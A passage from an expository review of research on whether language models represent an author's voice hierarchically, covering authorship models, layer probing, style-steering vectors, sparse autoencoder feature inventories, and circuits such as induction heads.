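Language models can detect style in much shorter texts. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) found that models recognise signs of an author's or genre's style in very short passages, and that both common and rare words help. In *Better Call Claude*, Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) asked four large models to find where the style changed from one sentence to the next in texts by several writers. Without any training on the task, the models did better than the baselines suggested for a standard competition. These results fit poorly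 with a scale hierarchy. Although a voice runs through everything an author writes, some evidence of it appears within a sentence or two, before there is any paragraph structure.

With ordinary next-token training, a model also learns whatever distinguishes an author's writing. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate GPT-2 from scratch on each of eight authors' works. Each model predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported Ruth Plumly Thompson's authorship of the fifteenth *Oz* book, which was originally published under L. Frank Baum's name. Better prediction doesn't show what the models learned, though, because the names of recurring characters could help as much as habits of punctuation.

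In 2015, *RNN Metadata for Mimicking Author Style* put the author's name in front of each stretch of text and trained a network to predict the next character. An early attempt with two layers and seven authors went badly. Given Shakespeare's name, the network once wrote a chapter heading and some drawing-room conversation. A network trained on about 30 books often produced prose visibly like the named author's. The write-up also suggests that style might come late in training because skilled writers differ from one another much less than English differs from gibberish, so a network gains more by learning English first. Voice could therefore be learned last even if it doesn't depend on lower-level patterns.

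### Topic passing for style

Current authorship models learn their own features, usually by contrastive training. Each training example has an anchor passage a, a second passage p by the same author, and some passages n by other people. The network turns each passage into vectors, and a scoring function s measures how similar two passages are. Training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{e^{s(a,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{s(a,n)/\tau}}$$

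where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. With τ = 0.1, a score of 0.8 for the same author and 0.6 for a single other author gives a loss of about 0.13. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69. Training therefore pulls passages by one author together and pushes the rest away.

Nothing in this formula refers to style. If one person in the collection always writes about ferries, the word "ferry" is enough to bring the loss down. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*. They trained a small network to recognise 203 researchers from the abstracts of their papers, and it identified the right author for 53.2% of new abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They then had a language model write fresh abstracts for the same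 papers from bare outlines, with no information about the authors. The network still identified the original author 31.0% of the time, so more than half of its apparent skill at recognising style did not depend on the author's style.

In the reverse experiment, a language model wrote up other people's papers in a given author's style, and the network's accuracy fell to 0.3%. Either the network couldn't recognise an author on an unfamiliar subject, or the language model couldn't carry a style over to one. The experiment can't show which.

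A model can rely much less on subject matter to identify an author if the other authors' passages are about the same subject as the anchor passage and the author's own second passage comes from a different work. Another check is to train a model on one kind of text and test it on another.

### Early layers travel better

Most authorship models use only the last layer of a transformer. LUAR (Rivera-Soto et al., 2021) samples 32-token excerpts from a writer's texts, runs them through a six-layer model related to BERT, and merges the last layer's activations into one vector for the writer. In *Layered Insights* (2025), Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues built a version that uses every layer. It produces seven vectors, one from each layer and one from the token embeddings before the first layer. Each vector has its own contrastive loss, and the final score combines all seven similarities.

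The table gives recall at 8, the percentage of cases in which the right author was among the model's top eight candidates.

| Trained on | Tested on | LUAR, last layer only | Version with every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit | 69.67 | 67.87 |
| Reddit | Amazon reviews | 71.84 | 72.63 |
| Reddit | Fan fiction | 42.50 | 43.26 |
| Amazon reviews | Amazon reviews | 82.54 | 84.68 |
| Amazon reviews | Reddit | 22.67 | 26.92 |
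| Amazon reviews | Fan fiction | 34.56 | 39.21 |
| Fan fiction | Fan fiction | 55.38 | 51.78 |
| Fan fiction | Reddit | 14.61 | 21.11 |
| Fan fiction | Amazon reviews | 37.12 | 56.69 |

The version with every layer did better in all six tests on a new kind of text, but worse in two of the three tests on the kind it had trained on. A method based on weighted word counts scored far lower in every test, reaching 21.46 when trained on fan fiction and tested on Amazon reviews. That method gives less weight to words that occur in nearly every text, which are the words Delta relies on, so its low scores are weak evidence that voice involves much more than counting.

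Alshomary and colleagues then left one layer at a time out of the combined score. For the model trained on fan fiction, leaving out any of layers 0 to 3 worsened performance on reviews and Reddit comments but improved it on fan fiction. Layers 4 to 6 mattered most on fan fiction. The model trained on Amazon reviews behaved similarly. The fan fiction model's later layers had apparently learned something specific to fan fiction writers, perhaps their favourite characters or plots, while the signs of authorship that carried over to other kinds of text came largely from the early layers. If voice were the most abstract pattern, one would expect the later layers to transfer best to other kinds of text.

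This shows that early layers can learn to separate authors, but the training forced them to by putting a loss on every layer, so it doesn't show where an ordinary language model represents voice. A version without the stored token vectors still scored 52.97 when trained on fan fiction and tested on reviews, compared with 37.12 for LUAR, so the effect isn't only a matter of vocabulary.

The researchers also probed the six-layer network before any authorship training, using a large set of probes for morphology (the forms of words), syntax, semantics and discourse. All four were easiest to read at layer 3, rather than at successively higher layers as we would expect in a hierarchy. After authorship training on Reddit, morphology was easiest to read at layer 4, syntax at layer 3, and discourse at layers 0 and 6. These results are hard to reconcile with any simple order, although the network is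 very small and Alshomary and colleagues warn that such probes may not be reliable.

### The same features, read at different depths

A network can contain everything it needs to recognise an author and still do it badly. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, compared models that start from the same 23-layer network, ModernBERT, and train on the same academic papers with the same contrastive loss. Only the scoring function differs. Under mean pooling, the model averages the vectors for all the tokens in a passage and compares the two averages. Under late interaction, it keeps a vector for every token, finds the best match for each one in the other passage, and adds up the matches:

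$$s(a,p) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(h_i^a, h_j^p)$$

A third model does the same with pairs of neighbouring tokens instead of single ones.

The task was to find other papers by the same team of authors. The wrong answers included papers from the same field, so subject matter was little help. Recall among the top 20 results was 0.121 with mean pooling and about four times as high with late interaction (0.485) and the version with token pairs (0.497). A general search model with no authorship training scored 0.167, higher than the mean-pooling model, which had been trained for the task.

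The successful models had not learned better features for style. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict properties such as average word length, punctuation density, and how often "the" and "we" occur, and the results were almost the same for all the models. At the best layer, a probe explained 57.5% of the variation in word length with mean pooling, 58.0% with late interaction, and 57.6% in the search model. For "the", the figure was 49.6% in every model. The features were equally available at the same layers, and authorship training hadn't created them.

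This argument has a gap, because each probe was given the average of a passage's token vectors, which is what mean pooling keeps. Late interaction could have improved the vectors of individual tokens in ways the average would hide. The researchers acknowledge that the probes concern only these features and don't show that the networks' representations are equivalent.

The researchers used activation patching to find out where the models used the information. They tested 148 sets of three passages, each about 130 tokens long. Each set had an anchor, a passage by the same team, and a passage by another team. In 50 sets, the other team was unrelated but worked in the same field, and in another 50 it shared at least one member with the anchor's team. In the remaining 48, the same-team passage came from a different field. The researchers ran the other team's passage through the network, replaced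 its activations at one layer with those from the same-team passage, and checked whether the model could again rank the right team first. They defined the layer where a model consolidated authorship as the first one where this worked more than 75% of the time. That was layer 10 with mean pooling, layer 16 with late interaction, and layer 15 with token pairs.

Kulumba and colleagues had predicted the difference from how each scoring function passes corrections back during training. Mean pooling gives every token in a passage of m tokens an equal share of the correction, 1/m, so an informative comma gets no more than any other token. The network has to combine the evidence into a form that averaging preserves, and they argue that this causes it to combine the evidence in earlier layers. With late interaction, only the tokens that provide a best match get a correction, and later layers can keep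 refining them.

The history of training roughly fits this. Under mean pooling, the most important layer moved down through the network, from the top at first to layer 15 after 3,000 steps, layer 13 after 10,000 and layer 9 at the end. Patching first did better than chance at layer 9 and passed 75% at layer 10. Under late interaction, layers 5 to 10 were briefly important, probably because the model was matching identical words, and then layers 19 and above became important instead.

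If these results hold, the question of which layer contains a writer's voice is badly posed, because the answer depends on a comparison made after the last layer. With the same network and the same training papers, changing that comparison made authorship consolidate five or six layers earlier or later.

But the failure of patching in the early layers is puzzling. The later layers compute only from the activations at the patched layer. If the researchers replaced these for every token, as the paper describes, the rest of the network should repeat its computation for the same-team passage and restore the right ranking, whichever layer they patched, including the first. The two passages could differ in length by up to five tokens, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the failure. The paper doesn't address this, so the exact layer numbers may depend on some detail of the procedure.

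The researchers list other limits. They tested one network, and 148 sets are too few to distinguish layer 15 from layer 16. The models also misranked 34 to 44% of the sets with overlapping teams, which left only 28 to 33 of those sets for patching.

### Human or machine

The chat models that most people use don't have a special scoring function, so they can only express what they represent about authorship through ordinary text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied this in six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The models had to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. This is a much coarser distinction than telling two human writers apart, but it raises the same question about information that a model has but doesn't use.

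The measure is d′, which is 0 when a score can't separate the two classes and negative when it puts them in the wrong order. Probes two-thirds of the way through the networks had a median d′ of 1.35 on chat messages cut to 25 words, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. These good scores aren't evidence of anything high-level, because a classifier that counted single words and pairs of words reached 1.73 on the chats and was nearly perfect on the other two. A probe on the average of the stored token vectors, before any layer had run, reached 1.48 on the chats. Laubrock also trained classifiers on strings of two to four characters, but the stated comparison is with the word classifiers, and the deep layers did no better than those.

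A probe trained to detect AI writing in newspaper articles tended to score human chat messages as slightly more AI-like than AI ones, with a median d′ of about −0.5. If the probe had learned a general concept of machine writing, at a higher level than the details of each kind of text, it should have worked on the chats too. The probes seem instead to have found a separate set of cues for each kind of text.

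The models' own answers reflected little of this information. After assistant training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper articles, so on average it leaned further towards "AI" for human articles than for AI ones. On the chats, most of the assistants treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, although the AI messages used more verbs. Laubrock then added 1,994 correctly labelled news articles to one model's training. Its d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper articles but was −0.58 on the chats, because the model had learned to use cues that were wrong for chat messages.

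### Steering towards a voice

Researchers can also try to make a model write in a voice by changing its activations. The usual recipe, set out in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), is to average a layer's activations over texts in the target style and subtract the average over contrasting texts. The result is a direction, v. While the model writes, a multiple of v goes into the residual stream at every token:

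$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{author}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}}, \qquad h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here λ sets the strength. If the neutral texts have the same content as the author's, subtracting them should remove most of the subject matter. In practice, a language model writes the neutral versions. *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025) found that probes could tell a user's own texts from these neutral versions at every layer. Their AUC, the chance of ranking a user's text above a neutral one, was always above 0.85 and rose with depth. If the tower is right, early layers should fail at this. But every user in the study was human, so the probes may have been separating human writing from model writing in general. Laubrock's results suggest that simple word counts could achieve much of that separation.

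Popp and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They steered Qwen3-4B towards each of their 203 researchers, using three sample abstracts per person. They computed one set of directions by the subtraction above and used a trained network to predict the other. Steering with the first set scored 34.5% on the authorship test and steering with the second scored 35.0%, against 31.0% with no steering, although the two sets of directions were almost at right angles to each other. They conclude that a style doesn't need one particular direction. That may be true, but the gains amount to only seven or eight abstracts out of 203, and they acknowledge that both sets might push the model towards human writing in general instead of towards any one author.

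They also found that the subtraction method worked best at layers 18 to 20 of 36, and that adding its directions at all 36 layers cut accuracy to 2.5%. The predicted directions worked about equally well at layers 18 to 20 and at all 36. The best layers therefore depended on the method, so the subtraction result doesn't by itself show that style is concentrated in the middle layers.

*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) comes closer to testing whether an author's voice has parts. The researchers had a language model rewrite an author's text to reverse one aspect of its style at a time, such as tone, vocabulary, syntax, figurative language, perspective or structure. Each rewrite gave a steering direction for that aspect, and the researchers merged several of these directions to steer the model.

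All the directions had a large component in common, which Tran and colleagues describe as a shared backbone of authorship. This component could be a high-level feature for the voice as a whole, but it could also represent only the difference between the author and the language model that wrote the rewrites. Every direction starts from the same author's text and subtracts text the model wrote, so the directions would share a component in either case. The researchers accept that the shared component may partly come from the model.

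After the shared part was removed, 60% of the pairs of directions pointed away from each other. Some of this is arithmetic, because vectors tend to point away from each other once their common part is gone. Adding the remainders back gives better evidence. Steering with the shared part alone scored 0.267 on a measure of similarity to the target style. Adding the remainders raised the score to 0.339, and reversing them lowered it to 0.153. On their own, the remainders pushed the text away from the target. The separate aspects therefore contribute something by addition, as they would in a profile.

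The method is worst at isolating the aspects of style that matter most for a hierarchy of patterns. When the model tried to change only an author's vocabulary, a judge agreed that vocabulary had changed most in 98.5% of cases. For structure, which includes how an argument or a paragraph is organised, the figure was 25.5%, because the rewrites had usually changed something else more. This makes it harder to interpret one result that favours higher-level patterns. Steering by figurative language alone scored 0.463 and by structure alone 0.399, compared with 0.310 for vocabulary and 0.103 for surface features. The higher scores could mean that voice lies mainly in the larger patterns, or that rewrites aimed at larger patterns change every aspect of style a little.

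A single direction built without separating the aspects scored only 0.055 on the same development data, while the merged one scored 0.485. The gap was much smaller in the main tests. On Reddit posts with Qwen3-4B, the first scored 0.655 and the second 0.678. Steering is erratic in general, and its effect varies with the concept, prompt, dataset and layer, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026).

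Even a direction that reliably produced an author's voice wouldn't show that the network had learned a higher-order pattern. Adding one vector at every token could change many small habits at once, such as using more commas, starting more sentences with "so" and using fewer adjectives, and readers would perceive the combination as one person's voice. Persona vectors, the directions for character traits that Runjin Chen and colleagues named in 2025, have the same limitation. A researcher can strengthen a trait with one vector without learning much about whether the network computes that trait from simpler features. A stricter test would hold the rates of words and punctuation fixed and check whether text steered towards the ferry writer still ended its paragraphs on an anticlimax. None of these steering studies tried that.

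One result bears on the prediction that a damaged network would still sound like the person it was imitating. Popp and colleagues also trained the model's weights directly to imitate authors from three examples. The authorship test then identified the intended author 49.8% of the time, close to the 53.2% for the real abstracts. But the writing got worse, with frequent repetition. A judge preferred the unsteered model's abstracts to the human originals 97.9% of the time, and the trained model's only 38.1% of the time. Repetition isn't the same as broken grammar, and the model may have copied phrases from the examples. Still, whatever features the test used to identify authors survived the drop in quality.

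## Inventories of features found without labels

A probe shows whether a property that a researcher has named, such as tense, can be read from a model's activations. It can't reveal features that nobody has thought of, and neither can steering directions for authors. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks the activations into many features without using labels, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to. Finding features for words in early layers and features for paragraphs and voices in later layers would be strong evidence for the hierarchy, because the hierarchy wasn't built into the autoencoder's training. The inventories so far partly fit this pattern. Features tied to single tokens appear in early layers and broader ones appear later, but near the final layer many features are about particular words again.

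### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A language model seems to represent more features than its activations have numbers, so each number contributes to many features and rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder takes the activation x at one layer and token, rewrites it as a list z of feature strengths, and rebuilds the activation from that list. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat each feature as a pair of directions, one that it reads from the activation and one that it adds to the rebuilt version. If these are e_i and d_i for feature i, the two steps are

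$$z_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The product e_i · x measures how strongly the feature is present, the function σ sets most of the strengths to zero, and b_i and c are constants. In the simplest version, training reduces

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy each number in the activation into its own feature and leave the rest of the dictionary unused.

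Suppose the activation for "ferry" has only three numbers, (1.7, 2.2, 1.0), and the dictionary has five features. Two of them, "past tense" and "question", are at zero. The other three are "the word *ferry*" at strength 2, "singular noun" at strength 1, and "transport" at strength 0.5. Leaving out the constants, the rebuilt activation is

$$2(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1(0, 0.6, 0.8) + 0.5(0.8, 0, 0.6) = (1.6, 2.2, 1.1)$$

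The squared error is 0.02. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.35 and the total loss is 0.37. Dropping "transport" would increase the error to 0.29 and lower the penalty only to 0.30, for a total of 0.59, so the feature is worth keeping. But if λ is 1, dropping "transport" lowers the total loss from 3.52 to 3.29. Whether the inventory includes "transport" depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

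Newer autoencoders mostly replace the penalty with a cap on how many features can be active. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the 4,096 numbers at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B using a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which 128 were active on average.

The features come without names, so researchers usually collect the texts where a feature is most active and ask a language model what those texts have in common. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, also checked the resulting descriptions by having a model use each one to predict whether the feature was active in new examples. The average score was between 0.81 and 0.85, depending on the autoencoder.

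A plausible label can still be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) lists two features from a model's first layer. The automatic label for one describes punctuation, especially commas, while the label for the other describes function words that act as "structural anchors" and are essential to grammatical cohesion. The paper lists the same 15 example tokens for both features, starting with "has", "been" and "the". Someone who read only the second label might think the first layer already parses sentences.

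### Words at both ends

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, searched 3.9 million features from six models for those that respond to essentially one word. To qualify, one word and its variants had to fill at least 60% of a feature's top 20 examples, the strongest activation had to be well above the second, and the token had to be a complete word. In GPT-2 small, 364 features qualified, and 91% of them were in layer 0.

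This is weaker support for starting with words than it seems. According to Cho and colleagues, layer 0 represents the identity of each token before attention has moved information between tokens, so features there would have little besides the token to respond to. Single-token features are also rare, making up 364 of the 294,912 features in the model's dictionaries, or about 0.12%. That count depends heavily on the definition, and dropping the requirement for a complete word raises it to 4,227.

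*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports a similar trend with a looser test. Single tokens most often activated features in early layers, and pairs of tokens most often activated features in later layers. No single token activated the remaining 24% of features, which seemed to have more interesting meanings. This supports the hierarchy at a small scale, from one token to two.

Liu and Deng compared each feature's weights with the model's vectors for tokens, without using example texts. If a feature's input direction matches the stored vectors for "ice" and "frozen", those words probably activate it. If its output direction matches the vectors the model uses to predict those words, the feature probably makes them more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, features tied to input words were very common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features tied to output words were almost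 absent at the start and made up over half of the last layer.

The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by inspection, but moving the cut-offs changed the pattern across layers only a little. Switching off one of the output features affected the predicted word much more than switching off a similar-sized feature from the same layer. In two Gemma-2 models, which use the same vectors for reading and predicting words, word-related features were common in the early and late layers and rarer in the middle.

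The middle-layer features were the most involved in attention, so the model probably combines much of its information there. Abstraction does not simply increase with depth. The last layers have to turn whatever the model has computed into a choice of word, so they don't contain the most abstract features. This fits the large probing survey, in which layers nearer the middle were best for classifying whole texts.

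### LinguaLens

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) produced an inventory that looks much more like the popular hierarchy. It relies partly on labels, because they started with 145 linguistic phenomena from textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. For each one they wrote 50 sentences that contained it and 50 near-copies that didn't, for example by changing "is eaten" to "eats". They looked for features in Llama-3.1-8B that switched on when the phenomenon was present and off when it wasn't. GPT-4o made the final selection from the ten best candidates.

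Jing and colleagues ran another 50 English sentences through the model's 32 layers to see where these features were active. They divided the results into four stages.

| Layers | Their description | Some of the most active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Morphology and basic syntax | Past tense, plural nouns, linking verbs, passive voice |
| 3–8 | Complex syntax and early pragmatics | Relative clauses, ellipsis, coordination, metaphor |
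| 9–16 | Discourse and pragmatics | Questions, discourse markers, coordination, politeness |
| 17–31 | Deep semantics and rhetoric | Personification, metaphor, topic and comment, politeness |

The stages have a recognisable order, but they overlap considerably. Metaphor appears in the second and fourth stages, coordination in the second and third, and politeness in the third and fourth. Fifty sentences is also a small sample for dividing 32 layers into stages. A diagram in the same paper puts two of the boundaries one layer earlier.

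Another of their measurements doesn't fit the stages. They measured how strongly the selected features activated at several depths, and all four types grew stronger towards the end. At layer 0, the average for English was 0.13 for pragmatics and only 0.03 for morphology, the reverse of what one would expect if pragmatics were built on word forms. Perhaps this is because a single word, such as "please", can signal politeness.

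In one test sentence, features for meaning did seem to need several layers of processing. At layer 6, a pronoun didn't activate the feature for the apple it referred to, but at layer 15 it did. The evidence that the model uses the LinguaLens features is mixed. Strengthening the politeness features made the output more polite in 60% of trials, compared with 32% for random features. But switching features off had little effect in four of the five published cases. For similes, switching off the features worked in 48% of trials, compared with 52% for random features. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features may compensate.

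### Slow features and fast ones

Features can be sorted by how long they stay active as well as by layer. A feature for plural nouns should switch on and off from word to word, while one for plant biology should stay active for a whole passage. Bhalla and colleagues argue that ordinary autoencoders tend to miss these slower features because they treat each token as if it came from a separate text.

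They set aside a fifth of the dictionary for slow features and applied a contrastive loss to it, the kind authorship models use. Here, the loss pulls together neighbouring tokens from the same text and pushes apart tokens from different texts. The other four-fifths had no such constraint and was trained only to account for what the slow features left out.

The slow features changed at the joins in a passage spliced together from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, while the main features from an ordinary autoencoder switched on and off from token to token. Across a set of exam questions, the slow features grouped tokens by subject and by question, and the others grouped them more by part of speech. The slow features' persistence is expected, since the training rewards features for staying active. The difference in grouping is more interesting because the training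 didn't specify subjects or parts of speech.

Bhalla and colleagues found both kinds of feature in the same activations, which shows that a model can represent a word's grammar and a passage's subject in the same layer. They used only layer 8 of one model and layer 12 of another, so their results don't show whether slow features generally appear in later layers. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further by giving each feature its own timescale. Measuring those timescales at every layer would be a useful test of the scale hierarchy.

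Wang and colleagues averaged activations over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens before training an autoencoder on them. They sampled 1,000 features and counted one as high-level if at least six of its ten strongest examples shared a concept that no fixed phrase or punctuation could explain. By this measure, 34.8% were high-level, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary token-level autoencoder trained on the same text and layer.

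Some of these features seem to represent how a passage is organised as well as its subject. One responded to backtracking, where a writer abandons a plan and tries another. Token-level features for backtracking relied heavily on words such as "wait". When the researchers removed those cues, the token-level features detected fewer than 5% of the passages, while the feature from averaged text still detected 66%. This is some of the better evidence that a model represents discourse relations beyond the words that signal them, but it comes from a single layer and does not show how the model computes the relation.

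### Animals and paragraphs

The word "hierarchy" can refer to two relations between features. One runs from general to specific, as from "animal" to "dog", and the other runs from part to whole, as from a word to a sentence to a paragraph. People who say that networks learn patterns of patterns mostly mean the part-to-whole relation, while much of the research on hierarchy in sparse autoencoders is about the general-to-specific one.

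A small dictionary might have one feature for animals, and a larger one trained on the same model might replace it with separate features for dogs, cats and horses. This is called feature splitting. Neither inventory is exactly wrong, so the number of features is a poor measure of how many concepts the model has.

Feature absorption is harder to spot. Suppose a model represents "dog" by adding an "animal" direction and a perpendicular "dog" direction, each of length 1. An autoencoder could use two features, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, or one combined "dog" feature that points between the two directions. The combined feature reconstructs the activation equally well at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ, so training favours it. The "animal" feature then stops responding to dogs but still responds to cats and horses. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't represent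 dogs as animals, though the "dog" feature still contains that information.

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, make this more costly. The first h features have to rebuild the activation without any help, and then the full dictionary has to rebuild it as well:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:h} \rVert^2 + \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert^2$$

Here m is the size of the full dictionary, and a cap limits how many features are active. If the small dictionary has room for "animal" but not for "dog", the animal feature has to respond to dogs, or the first term will get worse. The specific features can then add detail. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds in this relation more directly by giving each top-level feature its own set of lower-level ones.

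These designs may produce cleaner inventories, but training imposes a general-to-specific order on the features, so finding that order afterwards is weak evidence that the model itself is organized that way. The order also doesn't separate local patterns from broad ones. When Bhalla and colleagues tested a Matryoshka autoencoder, its first group of features held nearly all the readable information about both subject matter and parts of speech.

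### No sign of a grammar alarm

If a model has learned grammar, an inventory of its features might include one that responds to mistakes. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, looked for such features at four depths in each of six models. They used pairs of sentences that differ by one word and cover 13 grammatical phenomena, including agreement and the use of words like "ever".

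They picked the features that were more active on the ungrammatical sentences and set them to zero. If these features detected violations, the ungrammatical sentences should become more probable and the grammatical ones should hardly change.

The first usually happened, but the other two often didn't. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, switching off the features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23, so the features had apparently been lowering the probability of sentences in general. Only one phenomenon in GPT-2 passed all three tests with statistical significance, and none did in the other five models.

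Grammaticality may be available to a probe without having a feature of its own, which would reconcile this result with the probes that could distinguish grammatical sentences from corrupted ones in several languages. A probe can add up weak evidence from thousands of numbers, whereas Hardy and Padó needed a small set of features with a single function. They also mention less interesting explanations, such as absorption hiding the features or their method of ranking candidates missing them.

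### The autoencoder's share in the inventory

Some of what an inventory contains comes from the autoencoder, not the model. Wang and colleagues doubled the share of high-level features without changing the model. Cho and colleagues found that wider dictionaries contain more single-token features, and that ready-made autoencoders from different groups gave very different results. Single-token features were 46 times as common in a set for Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as in a set for Meta's Llama 3.1.

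The two sets describe different models, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the autoencoders alone. The search method also contributed, because it relied on patterns of activation, which a conversion step had altered in the Llama set. A second method, which compared the features' directions with the stored vectors for words, picked out 2,872 candidates in that set.

Cho and colleagues still found a difference when they compared autoencoders on the same model. Deleting the feature for a word did lasting damage to the model's prediction of that word with some autoencoders, but the prediction largely recovered with others. They suspect the training recipe, since the choice of activation function didn't explain the difference. An inventory by layer is therefore most convincing when several kinds of autoencoder agree on it, and few of these surveys have been checked that way.

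Even a perfect inventory wouldn't show which features the model computed from which others. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, come closer to testing for this kind of dependence. They grouped sparse features into 270 clusters and linked these to abilities on four levels: perception, representation, abstraction and application. They chose the levels themselves, using an educational theory, and the levels don't correspond to layers. One cluster, for spotting contradictions, has features in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15.

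Sun and colleagues then trained models on artificial reasoning tasks and found that adding examples of lower-level skills improved performance on higher-level ones, even when the total number of examples stayed the same. Learning one skill can therefore help a model learn another, but the features for the higher-level skill might not use those for the lower-level one. Researchers have to trace the connections between the features to find out.

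## How later features are computed from earlier ones

The most direct way to test whether later features are built from earlier ones is to trace the connections between them. Studies that do this have found short chains of two to four steps in language models. But several chains usually contribute in parallel to predicting the same word, and none of the circuits in these studies leads from sentence structure through paragraph structure to an author's voice.

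### Wheels and windows

The clearest example comes from images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examines individual neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. It describes a neuron in a fairly late layer that detects cars, using the outputs of window, wheel and car-body detectors in the previous layer.

Each detector connects to the car neuron through a small grid of weights, one for each position in the patch of image that the neuron covers. The weights for windows are positive at the top of the patch, and those for wheels are positive at the bottom. Suppose the patch has only two positions. Windows get a weight of +1 at the top and −0.5 at the bottom, and wheels get the reverse. Windows above wheels then give 1 + 1 = 2, while wheels above windows give −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, which the non-linear function turns into zero. The neuron therefore responds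 to a particular arrangement of parts, which makes it a detector of a pattern of patterns.

The weights are better evidence than pictures of what a neuron responds to, because they determine what the neuron computes. Interpreting them still depends on having labelled the window and wheel detectors correctly. Olah and colleagues checked their account of curve detectors more thoroughly. A curve detector adds up evidence from simpler curve detectors placed along the curve at matching angles, and curves facing the other way count against it. They set the weights of such a circuit by hand, following this description, and it behaved much like the original.

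They also found a longer chain of features that detects dogs. For three layers, the network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other. It then combines them in neurons that respond to both. The network could have used a much cruder method, such as checking for any mix of eyes, fur and snout.

In the layer after the car neuron, the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a pure car detector or building something larger from it. The researchers call this superposition. It probably saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, but it makes the computation hard to follow from neuron to neuron. Researchers who study text models have the same problem, so they often trace sparse features instead.

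### Doing without the whole object

A network can classify photographs well without assembling whole objects. In 2019 Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks called BagNets, which score each small patch of an image separately and then combine the scores, ignoring where the patches were. With patches 33 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide, a BagNet ranked the right category in its top five out of 1,000 for 87.6% of photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, a BagNet did about as well as AlexNet, the network that won the main competition in 2012.

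A BagNet can detect a wheel in one patch and a window in another, but it can't check that the window is above the wheel. Shuffling the patches would leave its answer unchanged, just as shuffling the words of a letter leaves its Delta unchanged. (BagNets are still deep networks, so they may well compose features within a patch.)

Also in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested ordinary networks on images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was only 22%. It rose to about 81% when the same design was trained on photographs repainted in the styles of many different paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The network could therefore learn to use shape, but training on ordinary photographs did little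 to encourage it.

Olah and colleagues note that people often struggle to explain how an object detector differs from a texture detector that happens to correlate with the object. The car neuron's weights help distinguish the two, because a detector of shiny metal wouldn't depend on wheels being at the bottom. But BagNets show that a network can reach high accuracy without that kind of object detector. Similarly, a language model that writes a decent paragraph doesn't necessarily compute the paragraph's structure from its sentences.

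### Induction heads

The best-understood example of composition in language models is much simpler than grammar. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which continue a string that appeared earlier in the text. If a model reads "Captain Quill waved. Captain", then "Quill" is a good guess for the next word because it followed "Captain" last time, even if the name never appeared in training.

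The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. At every token, the earlier head attends to the previous token and records its identity in the residual stream. The stream at "Quill" then encodes both the current token, "Quill", and the previous one, "Captain".

The later head compares the second "Captain" with these records. Attention converts the resulting scores into weights by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by their sum. If a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0, the sum here is about 152.4.

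| Token | Recorded previous token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| Quill | Captain | 5 | 0.974 |
| waved | Quill | 0 | 0.007 |
| . | waved | 0 | 0.007 |
| Captain | . | 0 | 0.007 |

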